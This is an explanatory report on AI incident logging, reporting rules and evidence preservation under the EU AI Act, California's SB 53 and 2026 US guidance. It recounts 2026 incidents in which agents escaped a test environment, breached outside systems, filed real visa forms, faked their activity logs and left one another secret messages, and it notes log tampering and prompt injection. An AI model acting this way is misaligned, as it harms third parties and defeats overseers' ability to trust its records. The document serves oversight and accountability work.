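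Developers must also write technical documentation and, under Article 18, keep it available to authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. Developers (under Article 19) and deployers (under Article 26) must keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep their logs under financial services law instead.

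Both log duties cover only logs under the company's own control. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that the Act treats a chain of services and a model as one system with one developer and one deployer. A company that only supplies the language model inside a hiring tool therefore has no duty under Articles 19 and 26 to keep that tool's logs. The tool's developer would have to secure those logs by contract.

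None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for hiring and similar uses, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation did not change the text of the four articles. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products, such as medical devices, covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

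If a developer put a system on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. Until then, the developer can keep selling new copies. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The amendment also lets small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger ones, submit their technical documentation on a simplified form.

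A European standard planned for publication in May 2027 may say more about what to log. The draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), was open for public comment until 20 August 2026. It defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that a system was working like the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. An investigator needs more than this, because software can work exactly like the version on the market and still reject a good applicant due to a flaw that every copy shares.

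The Act also requires human oversight. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can meet the recording duty without showing whether anyone could have intervened effectively. For example, an entry showing that a recruiter clicked "confirm" does not establish that she had seen enough to disagree.

### A decision in January and an inquiry in September

Suppose the hiring software goes on sale after the new duties begin and rejects the applicant on 14 January 2028. Both the employer and the software's developer delete logs after six months. The company that supplies the language model keeps requests and answers for only 30 days, as Anthropic did by default in 2025, so it deletes its copy on 13 February.

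The applicant complains on 3 July, after learning that a former colleague with a weaker CV got an interview. The personnel department defends the decision but does not tell the IT staff to keep the logs of her application, which are deleted on 14 July. A regulator opens an inquiry on 11 September.

| Question | Can investigators still answer it? |
|---|---|
| What had the developer designed and tested the software to do? | Yes, from the technical documentation |
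| What did the applicant send? | Yes, if she kept a copy |
| Which version scored her application, and what was the threshold? | Only if the companies kept dated records of updates and settings |
| What did the software extract from her CV? | No |
| What score did she get? | No |
| Did the outside language model return a faulty answer? | No |
| Did a recruiter review the application? | Only from the recruiter's memory |
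| How did the software score the people she competed with? | No |

The regulator could run her CV through the software again. If the developer had archived the January version, this would show how that version usually treats the CV, but not whether the CV had arrived intact or whether a recruiter had overruled a good score. The regulator could also examine other applicants' logs, but by September these would go back only to 11 March. If the developer had updated the model in February, those logs would all come from a later version.

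The employer could have saved its own logs and the developer's by giving an instruction to preserve them in the eleven days between the complaint and the deletion. If the applicant had complained two weeks later, the logs would already have been deleted.

Six months is the Act's minimum, and the appropriate period for the employer to keep logs may be longer, because people often learn late that they may have grounds to complain about a rejection. CEN's draft standard would require developers of systems that can cause irreversible harm to provide for keeping logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. The draft counts interference with fundamental rights as harm, but it is debatable whether losing one job opportunity is irreversible.

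### Protecting the record from changes

Staff who made a mistake may want to edit the log afterwards. An AI system with access to its own records could also falsify them, and investigators of a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face found falsified records. Logs therefore need to be stored where neither the staff nor the AI system can alter them.

Most AI agents write to a simple log file with weaker protection than operating systems give their own logs, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). The paper recommends append-only storage, which lets a program add entries but not change old ones, or tamper-evident storage, which reveals changes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that the cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has also called for logs that agents cannot tamper with.

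A common way to make a log tamper-evident is to chain its entries together. For each entry e, the software computes a short code h, called a hash, from the entry and the previous hash:

h₅ = H(e₅, h₄)

Here H is a function for which nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same result. If someone later changes the third entry, its hash no longer matches, and neither do the hashes after it. A person who controls the whole log could recompute those hashes, so an outside party should regularly receive a copy of the latest one.

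This reveals changes to existing entries but not actions that the agent never logged. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* therefore recommends checking an agent's log against a record that the agent does not write. In the press email example, the mail server keeps such a record. If the server's record lists three emails and the agent's log lists two, the agent's log is incomplete.

### How much to keep, and for how long

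Logs that can explain a decision also contain CVs, private emails and medical details, and a thief who obtains the logs gets all of it. Storing them also costs money. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* finds that, for agents, the most expensive things to record and search are the links showing how information and actions depended on one another.

Some customers want no records kept, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both offered approved customers agreements to store no inputs or outputs unless the law required it. Ezell and colleagues concede that a thorough investigation may be impossible in such cases, though they think strict conditions for approval could reduce some incidents, such as misuse. They recommend that companies keep complete logs for an initial period and extend that period when an incident needs investigation. Companies should set a longer initial period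 for agents that do riskier work, such as helping with financial decisions or making purchases from a user's account.

An extension helps only if someone notices the problem in time, which the rejected applicant did with eleven days to spare. A company could reduce the risk of noticing too late by keeping some parts of the record longer than others. Versions, thresholds, scores, times and reviewers' names take up little space and are less sensitive than whole CVs. If the employer had kept them for three years, the regulator could have established the applicant's score, the threshold and whether a recruiter reviewed her application. A hash of the CV would also have let the regulator check that the copy she supplied was the file the software received, but the record of what the software extracted from it would still have been lost.

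Storage that nobody can alter protects records from tampering, but it also keeps personal data that the company ought to erase. *Beyond Predictable Paths* leaves the problem of storing less while still resisting tampering to further research. In the meantime, companies can encrypt sensitive fields and limit who may read the logs and for what purpose.

### Rehearsing the request

A company with a retention policy may still be unable to produce a record. Most mid-sized companies have such policies but often cannot prove that the policies cover a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

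In March 2026, technology manager Kostakis Bouzoukas proposed a regular exercise in which staff from several departments reconstruct one recent case by a deadline. His article in The Regulatory Review, *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some uses, with the time allowed depending on the risk. A regulator could request the same exercise during a routine inspection or after a complaint.

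The case file has four parts. The first is an audit trail of the input, the output, the action taken and any human edits, with the time of each. The second records the model in use at the time, its instructions and settings, and who approved important changes. The third must trace the main information behind the outcome to its sources. The fourth names the person responsible for review and lists the checks made at the time and any changes made afterwards.

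Bouzoukas imagines a firm whose AI tool gives a customer's complaint low priority. When asked why, the firm can produce an ethics statement and a governance chart, but no dated record connecting the complaint to the tool's output, any human review and the final decision. He sees this failure as a sign of a weakness that the firm should assign someone to fix and then test again, but not as proof of wrongdoing.

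The idea comes from cybersecurity exercises, and Bouzoukas offers no results from companies that have tried it with AI. A single drill is also a weak test. If 10% of a company's case records are incomplete, one randomly chosen case has a 90% chance of passing. Twelve monthly drills would have about a 72% chance (1 − 0.9¹²) of finding at least one incomplete record. This assumes the cases are chosen at random, so someone other than the team being tested should choose them.

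The age of the case used in a drill also matters. The employer in the invented example began deleting a case's records after six months, so it could have passed a drill on a recent case every month but would have failed one on a seven-month-old case.

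## When an incident must be reported, and to whom

A regulator can order a company to save its logs only if the regulator learns of an incident before the company deletes them. Somebody therefore has to report the incident, and the law has to specify which events must be reported, how soon and to whom.

The EU AI Act imposes two reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software for hiring, credit scoring or medical diagnosis. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable models. By default, these include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. In the United States, California's SB 53 covers developers of "frontier" models, for which the threshold is 10²⁶ operations. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says that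 no federal law clearly requires developers to report when an agent breaks out of their control. However, a White House task force demanded immediate disclosure in October 2026.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | The national market surveillance authority | December 2027 or August 2028 |
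| AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | One of four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, a suitable authority such as the police | January 2026 |
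| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Essentially the same incidents as in California | 72 hours | State authorities; in New York, a new agency called DIGIT | Start of 2027 |
| White House demand | Incidents involving a developer's models | Immediately | Federal officials, through a process still in design | October 2026 |

### Serious incidents under the AI Act

The AI Act defines a serious incident by the resulting harm. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes four kinds from the definition: death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The system can lead to the harm indirectly. If a diagnostic tool misses a tumour and a doctor relies on the result and sends the patient home, the developer may have to report the incident,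 even though the doctor made the decision.

For systems that judge people, the category of fundamental rights matters most. Hiring software that scored women lower because of their sex would probably fall under it. Software that misread a date on one applicant's CV is harder to classify. The mistake breaks no equality law, but EU data protection law, which also protects a fundamental right, requires accurate data. DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms vague or undefined, which industry has criticised. The European Commission consulted on draft guidance in September 2025 but had not published a final version by late May 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

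Article 73 requires the developer to report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The developer can send an incomplete report first. A deployer that notices a serious incident must immediately tell the developer and then the authority. A company that fails to report risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

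The EU postponed this reporting duty to the same dates as the logging rules, according to the *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* from Latvia's central bank. Until December 2027, the AI Act does not require anyone to report when a hiring or credit system harms someone.

Article 55 already applies, but it doesn't set a deadline in days. It requires a developer to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" any serious incident, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The deadlines come from the Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily sign and follow to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise a first report within 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for the other harms. Cybersecurity breaches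 are not among the four harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident, and this mismatch became important in the summer of 2026.

### Critical safety incidents in American state law

SB 53 sets a higher bar. The text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and this results in death or bodily injury.
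- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

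Only the last of these can apply when nobody has been harmed. If someone stole the weights of a frontier model, SB 53 would require the developer to report the theft to the state only if it led to death or injury. An analysis by the California Legislature records amendments that limited certain categories to incidents "that actually result in harm".

California keeps the reports confidential and exempts them from its public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and the governor an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. Until the first summary appears, outsiders cannot judge how well the reporting duty works. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

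### The White House demand

In October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force announced that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the task force then asked Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to design a reporting process. A day later the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and the standards institute NIST issued voluntary practices for handling incidents that arise while developers train or test advanced agents.

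These practices define a "super intelligence control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and those actions compromise the policies, controls or security measures that its operator uses to limit the task or preserve human oversight. The definition does not require harm to anyone outside the company. It excludes events in which an attacker directed the agent, for example through prompt injection. An attack like EchoLeak, in which commands hidden in an email could make Microsoft's assistant reveal data, would therefore not count. This distinction may be hard to apply in a first report, because investigators often need an agent's full transcript to tell whether hidden text misled it.

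### Four incidents from 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the environment of an internal cybersecurity test and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Another OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it. An Anthropic model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

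| Incident | Reportable under Article 55? | Reportable under SB 53? | Covered by the White House demand? | How it came to light | How long disclosure took |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Disputed; OpenAI did report it | No, according to state officials | Yes, if it happened today | Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and OpenAI later published an account | OpenAI linked the intrusion to its test days after Hugging Face had stopped it, and went public by 10 August at the latest |
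| Medicare statistics portal | Doubtful, unless a cybersecurity breach is enough | No clear trigger | Yes, if it happened today | OpenAI discovered the breach and emailed the Australian government | A month from discovery to the email |
| Companies breached in the Gemini test | Doubtful, unless a cybersecurity breach is enough | No clear trigger | Yes, if it happened today | *The Wall Street Journal* asked Google for comment | Nearly two months until Google told the public |
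| Visa forms | Unlikely, since the model breached no system | No clear trigger | Yes | Anthropic told the government and published an account | About five months from the first form to publication in October |

Only the answer on Hugging Face in California comes from officials. The others come from applying the published rules to the public facts. Fischer and Presta also conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the reporting threshold in SB 53. The New York and Illinois laws probably would not change that, because they shorten the deadline but use essentially the same definition.

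OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for a month before it told the Australian government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation. A short deadline would help in such a case, especially if the first report can be incomplete. Developers can amend a report later under SB 53, and complete one later under Article 73. But reports under SB 53 and Article 55 go to public authorities, so neither would have required OpenAI to tell the organisation whose portal its agent had breached.

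A reporting deadline helps much less when the developer does not know what its model has done. In July an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer writes that Anthropic detected this in late September and notified the department in early October, and that the police criticised a delay of roughly two months. Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew. SB 53's 15 days start when a developer discovers an incident, so Anthropic might have met that deadline had the law covered the tip. In the Hugging Face case, the victim noticed first. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported that Hugging Face had shut the intrusion down on its own before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's testing.

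### The dispute over Hugging Face in the EU

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The report does not show whether OpenAI was required to make it, because a company may report out of caution, and under the Code of Practice a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

Fischer and Presta doubt that the duty applied, because the attack did not cause death or injury, disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously harm property. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

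Much depends on whether the Commission's documents can add to the four harms listed in the Act. The Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, and the Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting them. But Fischer and Presta point out that the guidelines are not binding, and a company could argue in court that the Act's list is complete. OpenAI would find this harder to argue because it signed the Code in 2025 and so promised to report serious cybersecurity breaches. A developer that has not signed could rely on the Act's narrower list. The compromise of Hugging Face's servers could instead qualify as serious harm to property, depending on how much damage the agents did and whether a court counts data as property.

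OpenAI did not report every incident. In September 2026 a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the company had sent no formal report about RubyGems, an online software registry that its agents had targeted in May (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, 2026). The company also had not reported that its agents had turned a German-language website into an improvised message board. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may interpret the reporting duty rather narrowly.

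Even basic facts about such filings can be hard to establish from outside. Citing remarks by a Commission spokesperson, the compliance consultant Bas Hennis wrote in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (2026) that OpenAI had filed a report about the German-language website. Euractiv, which covered the same remarks, reported that it had not. Hennis also notes that the Commission would not reveal when the report had arrived, so the public could not check whether OpenAI had filed it "without undue delay". The AI Office later judged OpenAI's disclosure on Hugging Face insufficient and opened an investigation.

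### Why California said no

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Three of the four categories plainly did not apply, since nobody had died or been injured and no one has suggested damage anywhere near $1 billion. It is less clear whether the fourth, on deception, applied. Outside investigators reported in late August, after Snow had spoken, that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This happened during an evaluation, but the law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, and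 OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. The state would still have to find that the deception demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and the law does not explain how to measure that.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November, the state government published recommendations that include broader incident reporting and a power to order the emergency shutdown of a model (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). The recommendations do not change the law until the legislature acts.

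### What GovAI recommends

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, used the Hugging Face incident to examine the EU and state rules. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief that Zaheed Kara published in September 2026, observes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, breached companies, government evaluators and the developers' own announcements. Since several jurisdictions already had reporting duties, Kara concludes that the duties have important gaps. The brief makes seven recommendations:

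1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions to whoever runs it.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early and candid reports by piloting safe harbours, which would limit the legal consequences for a company that comes forward.
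7. Require developers to plan how they will fix a failure, check that they carry out the plan, and make sure that the whole industry learns the lessons.

The first two would have made the most difference to the incidents of 2026. Three of the four in the table (Hugging Face, Gemini and the visa forms) happened during tests, and none led to a known death or injury. Attribution matters because the victim is often the first to notice. Hugging Face could see that someone had broken into its servers, but a victim can report what happened as an AI incident only if it can tell that an AI agent was responsible and whose agent it was.

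The third and seventh recommendations concern what happens after a regulator receives a report. OpenAI's notice to the AI Office did not automatically create a duty to let outsiders investigate, and EU law does not require developers to routinely share the lessons of an incident with one another. Other developers can therefore repeat the same mistake even if the regulator receives every report on time.

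### The case for and against reporting near misses

If the law requires reports only after serious harm, regulators learn of a weakness only after it has hurt someone. Near misses are more common than disasters and often have the same causes. Hoefer argues that a collection of them can show which controls keep failing, which safeguards catch the failures, and which alarming events rarely lead to harm. In the United States, pilots can report near misses in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate or have the power to punish them.

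AI rules have begun to cover near misses. The federal practices of October 2026 define a control near miss as an event that did not become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. They also set up voluntary channels for sharing such events with the three agencies. The AI Act does not mention near misses, but Hennis finds three mentions of them in the Code of Practice. Signatories must take them into account when they identify risks, update their report on a model, and decide whether to reassess their whole safety framework. So they have to keep track of near misses but do not have to report each one to the AI Office.

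A practical objection to requiring reports of near misses is that they could overwhelm officials. Suppose a developer's agents carry out a million tasks a day, and one in 20,000 includes a step that the operator's rules forbid. If each counted as a near miss, that company alone would send 50 reports a day. Officials could read only a few of them closely, and a report about a break-in could sit unread among dozens about agents that had opened the wrong folder.

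A law could require an individual report whenever an AI agent gains unauthorised access to another organisation's system, whether or not anyone suffers harm, and require only periodic totals for events below that threshold. California's governor counts "dozens" of recent incidents in which models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, few enough for an agency to read a report on each. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, treats mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels as separate design choices. Whether a regulator or another kind of agency should receive the reports is another such choice.

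Cost is a more serious concern for small companies. Sending a report costs little, but having engineers reconstruct an agent's actions is expensive. The current duties for frontier models fall mainly on very large developers, which can afford this. If lawmakers extended these duties to every company that runs agents, they would need a shorter form and a higher threshold for small firms. Otherwise, many small firms would probably not look for incidents at all.

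Companies also fear incriminating themselves. A candid report describes what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer observes that this information is as useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. In the United States, companies cannot invoke the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination. The Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this gives companies limited protection, because a plaintiff may need only the facts in the report. California's confidentiality rule protects companies better, but it also keeps the public from learning what happened.

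Developers who fear being candid must also weigh the risks of silence. Cruise faced a criminal charge because of what it left out of its report on the San Francisco crash. But that risk exists only where the law requires a report. A developer whose incident falls below the threshold can lawfully keep quiet, and so avoid both the lawsuit and the penalty for hiding the facts. Voluntary reporting therefore needs legal protection more than mandatory reporting does.

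### Reports from users, researchers and other companies

Reporting duties that fall only on frontier developers won't reveal incidents the developers fail to notice or choose to withhold. Independent security researchers revealed the RubyGems incident in September 2026, about four months after it happened. Outside reports are needed for ordinary systems too. The developer of the hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied confirmed its racial bias only after the researchers brought it their findings. That bias had built up over thousands of scores, so there was no single event to report.

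In California, members of the public can report critical safety incidents through the same online portal as developers, which is linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Under SB 53, Cal OES must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public. The form must also cover why the incident qualifies and whether it involved the internal use of a model, but a user or a hacked company seldom knows either.

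Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that the state laws also cover too few systems. They criticise New York's RAISE Act for deciding which models to cover by the resources used to train them. A small model can do serious damage if someone gives it tools and lets it act without supervision, so they would judge risk by an agent's autonomy, its tools and where it operates. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

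When people run a model on their own computers, its developer cannot see what it does and has nothing to report. Matias and Zhang would therefore collect reports from the whole supply chain, including the companies that deploy agents. They also want common standards for what a report contains and tools that make reporting easier, because the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting.

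Outside reports can be hard to prove. The researchers who exposed the RubyGems incident alleged that OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI responded that it could not confirm the allegation and that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. OpenAI holds the transcripts that could settle the matter. Regulators therefore need to treat such reports as a reason to request the developer's records, without requiring proof first.

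## Preserving evidence in the first days after an incident

A company that learns its AI system has caused harm usually wants to fix the system at once, often before any regulator has asked for records, but the fix can destroy evidence of what went wrong. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes an invented case in which a financial advice firm uses an AI agent built on another company's language model. Over several weeks, the agent steers clients toward a fraudulent product, and eventually it makes an unauthorised transaction. Possible causes include poisoned training examples, a false document planted in the store the agent searches, instructions hidden in a text it read, a model update by the supplier, and weak checks on the payment tool.

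Each of these possible causes suggests a repair, and each repair can remove evidence.

| Repair | What it achieves | What it can destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the servers | Ends whatever the agent is doing | The contents of memory, including unfinished tasks |
| Delete the suspicious document | Stops the agent from reading it | The text, its date and the name of whoever added it |
| Rewrite the instructions or tighten the payment checks | Blocks similar transactions | The wording and settings in force at the time |
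| Retrain or replace the model | Removes behaviour the model learned | The chance to rerun the case on the model that failed |
| Withdraw the system | Protects every client | All of the above, if someone then clears the machines |

In the invented case, the firm finds that the false document alone does not reproduce the behaviour, and the supplier traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples. If the firm had deleted the document without copying it, it could not have ruled the document out as the cause, and might have switched the agent back on with the real fault still in the model.

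Security Magazine's *Best practices for incident response* (2020) covers a joint cybersecurity advisory from CISA and its foreign counterparts, which lists repairing systems too early and failing to preserve logs among common mistakes. But a company can't leave a harmful system running to preserve evidence, so it has to stop the harm while changing as little as possible.

### An order of work

For the financial agent, stopping the harm means cancelling its permission to make payments and suspending its machine, which preserves the memory that a restart would clear. At a May 2026 workshop held by NIST (2026), Kyriakos Lambros of the security firm Zenity argued that companies have to contain an agent by limiting what it is authorised to do, rather than by isolating part of a network as older plans would. Ordinary software can be easier to stop. If hiring software rejects good applicants, for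 example, the employer can leave it untouched and have recruiters make the decisions.

The firm should then copy whatever will disappear soonest. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank nine kinds of evidence in this order:

1. the processor memory that holds the model's calculations
2. the full text the model received, including instructions and retrieved documents
3. messages travelling to and from the agent's tools
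4. the ordinary memory of the machine running the agent
5. logs
6. the document store
7. saved records of the agent's actions, and its own stored notes
8. the model's weights
9. the training data and the record of how the developer used it

Some of the evidence is gone before anyone notices an incident. New calculations may overwrite processor memory within a single request, and the text the model received is usually lost when the request ends unless the company was already saving it. On the first day, the company can realistically copy the suspended machine's memory, turn off automatic log deletion, and tell staff to keep their messages. It should also ask its suppliers to preserve their records. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026) gives OpenAI's default retention period for business customers' requests as 30 days.

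Next, the firm should freeze the versions and settings and make dated copies of the document store, the standing instructions, the agent's permissions and the software around the model. If the incident happened on Monday and the firm copies the document store on Friday, the copy shows only what the store contained on Friday. Unless the store keeps a history of changes, nobody may be able to tell what the agent could have read on Monday.

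Investigators need a copy of the model that they can run. Along with the weights, it should include the software that prepares the input and settings such as temperature, because these also affect the output. Whoever makes the copy should test it on cases with known outputs before anyone dismantles the original system. Because a language model's answers vary, investigators may have to run it many times. If a fault appears in 2% of runs, there is a 36% chance that it won't appear in 50 reruns (0.98⁵⁰).

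A firm that rents a model can't copy it, so it has to ask the supplier to keep the version it was using available. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that a supplier may update or retire a model without telling anyone. In their example, a regulator keeps transcripts and the version names that companies reported, then learns that the model has already changed. They call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record that ties an output to the model version, settings and retrieved documents that produced it. There is no standard way to do this yet.

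Finally, the firm has to keep a chain of custody, which is a record of who handled each item from the first copy onwards. An entry might name the engineer who copied the payment logs at 16:20 on 3 March, give the file's hash, and note that she passed the copy to an outside investigator at 18:05. Investigators should work only on duplicates of the first copy. The hash would reveal later changes to the file, but not whether someone altered the logs before 16:20. The firm should therefore make the first copy early and, if possible, have someone outside the team that runs the system make it.

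### The American practices of October 2026

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary federal guidance that followed the summer's escapes from test environments, addresses the same subject for the most advanced agents. It groups ten practices into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The response stage contains "Collect, Retain, and Analyze Evidence" (practice 5) and "Mitigate and Shut Down Undesired Activity" (practice 6). In Hoefer's summary, developers should preserve evidence, reconstruct what their agents did, keep tamper-resistant logs, look for the root cause and write a report.

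A developer should cut off a dangerous agent, such as one breaking into another company's servers, before collecting evidence, and should use a method that leaves the agent's memory and files intact. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) lists shutdown (practice 6) after evidence collection (practice 5), but it does not require developers to delay the shutdown while harm continues. It tells them to apply the practices continuously throughout an incident, and its first practice includes building ways to rapidly block, contain or terminate an agent once someone detects a problem.

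That method has to exist before the incident, particularly because some of the recommended safeguards can destroy evidence. The agencies advise developers to run agents on single-use infrastructure where possible. This leaves an agent fewer places to hide messages or copies of itself, but if the environment deletes itself after each run, the evidence is lost too. Developers can avoid this by delaying deletion until the logs and files have reached separate storage, and by cancelling it automatically when a monitor raises an alarm. The agencies also recommend drills, which could test whether this works.

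Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the guidance calls for policies on when to take a model or test offline, and for executives to decide, after hearing the risks, whether to pause or restart. Developers should also verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work (practice 7). An executive deciding on a restart could also confirm that someone has copied the evidence and tested the copies, since a restart may overwrite what remains.

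The practices may also help deployers, but the methods are still developing. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists evidence collection among the areas that need further work.

### Article 73(6) of the EU AI Act

The AI Act will impose a narrow but binding duty to preserve evidence. Under Article 73(6), a developer that has reported a serious incident must promptly investigate it, assess the risk, take corrective action and cooperate with the authorities. It must also inform the authorities before performing "any investigation which involves altering the AI system concerned" in a way that may affect a later evaluation of the causes. Article 73 takes effect in December 2027 at the earliest.

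Suppose a diagnostic tool has missed tumours, and its developer wants to retrain it without one hospital's scans to see whether those scans caused the errors. The developer has to tell the authority first if retraining would overwrite the only copy of the failed model. The rule does not apply if the developer retrains a duplicate, because the original stays unchanged.

It is less clear whether the rule covers repairs. It restricts investigations that alter a system, and a developer could argue that an urgent patch is a corrective action, which the same paragraph requires. Article 20 also requires a developer to immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall a system it has reason to think breaks the Act. An authority could reply that a patch destroys evidence just as an experiment does, and that exempting repairs would defeat the rule's purpose. The developer can satisfy both duties by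 disabling the system and keeping a copy before patching it.

The rule also requires the developer only to inform the authority, not to get permission or wait, so a developer could send an email and overwrite the model five minutes later. The investigations the rule describes follow the report, which may come as late as 15 days after the developer learns of the incident. A developer that changes its system before reporting could argue that the restriction had not yet begun.

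Other companies in the supply chain can also change the evidence. Article 73(6) binds the developer, and as Dehghantanha and Homayoun note, Article 73 applies to a deployer only if it cannot reach the developer. A hospital could therefore change the tool's alert threshold without breaking this rule. Article 73(6) also does not mention a supplier whose language model is built into the developer's product, or specify which logs, versions and copies anyone must keep. Some systems change as their document stores or stored notes grow with use, so leaving them running could alter the evidence as much as patching them.

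Article 55, which already applies to the most capable general-purpose models, contains no equivalent restriction on altering the model. Under the Code of Practice, signatories are expected to keep the information they gather about a serious incident for at least five years. This does not cover data that a developer deletes before collecting it, for example by wiping a server on the first day.

### The order to keep ChatGPT conversations

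Courts can order much broader preservation. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar claims. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's conversation logs as evidence of how often it reproduced their articles. OpenAI normally removed conversations within 30 days of a user deleting them, and the publishers argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete those conversations.

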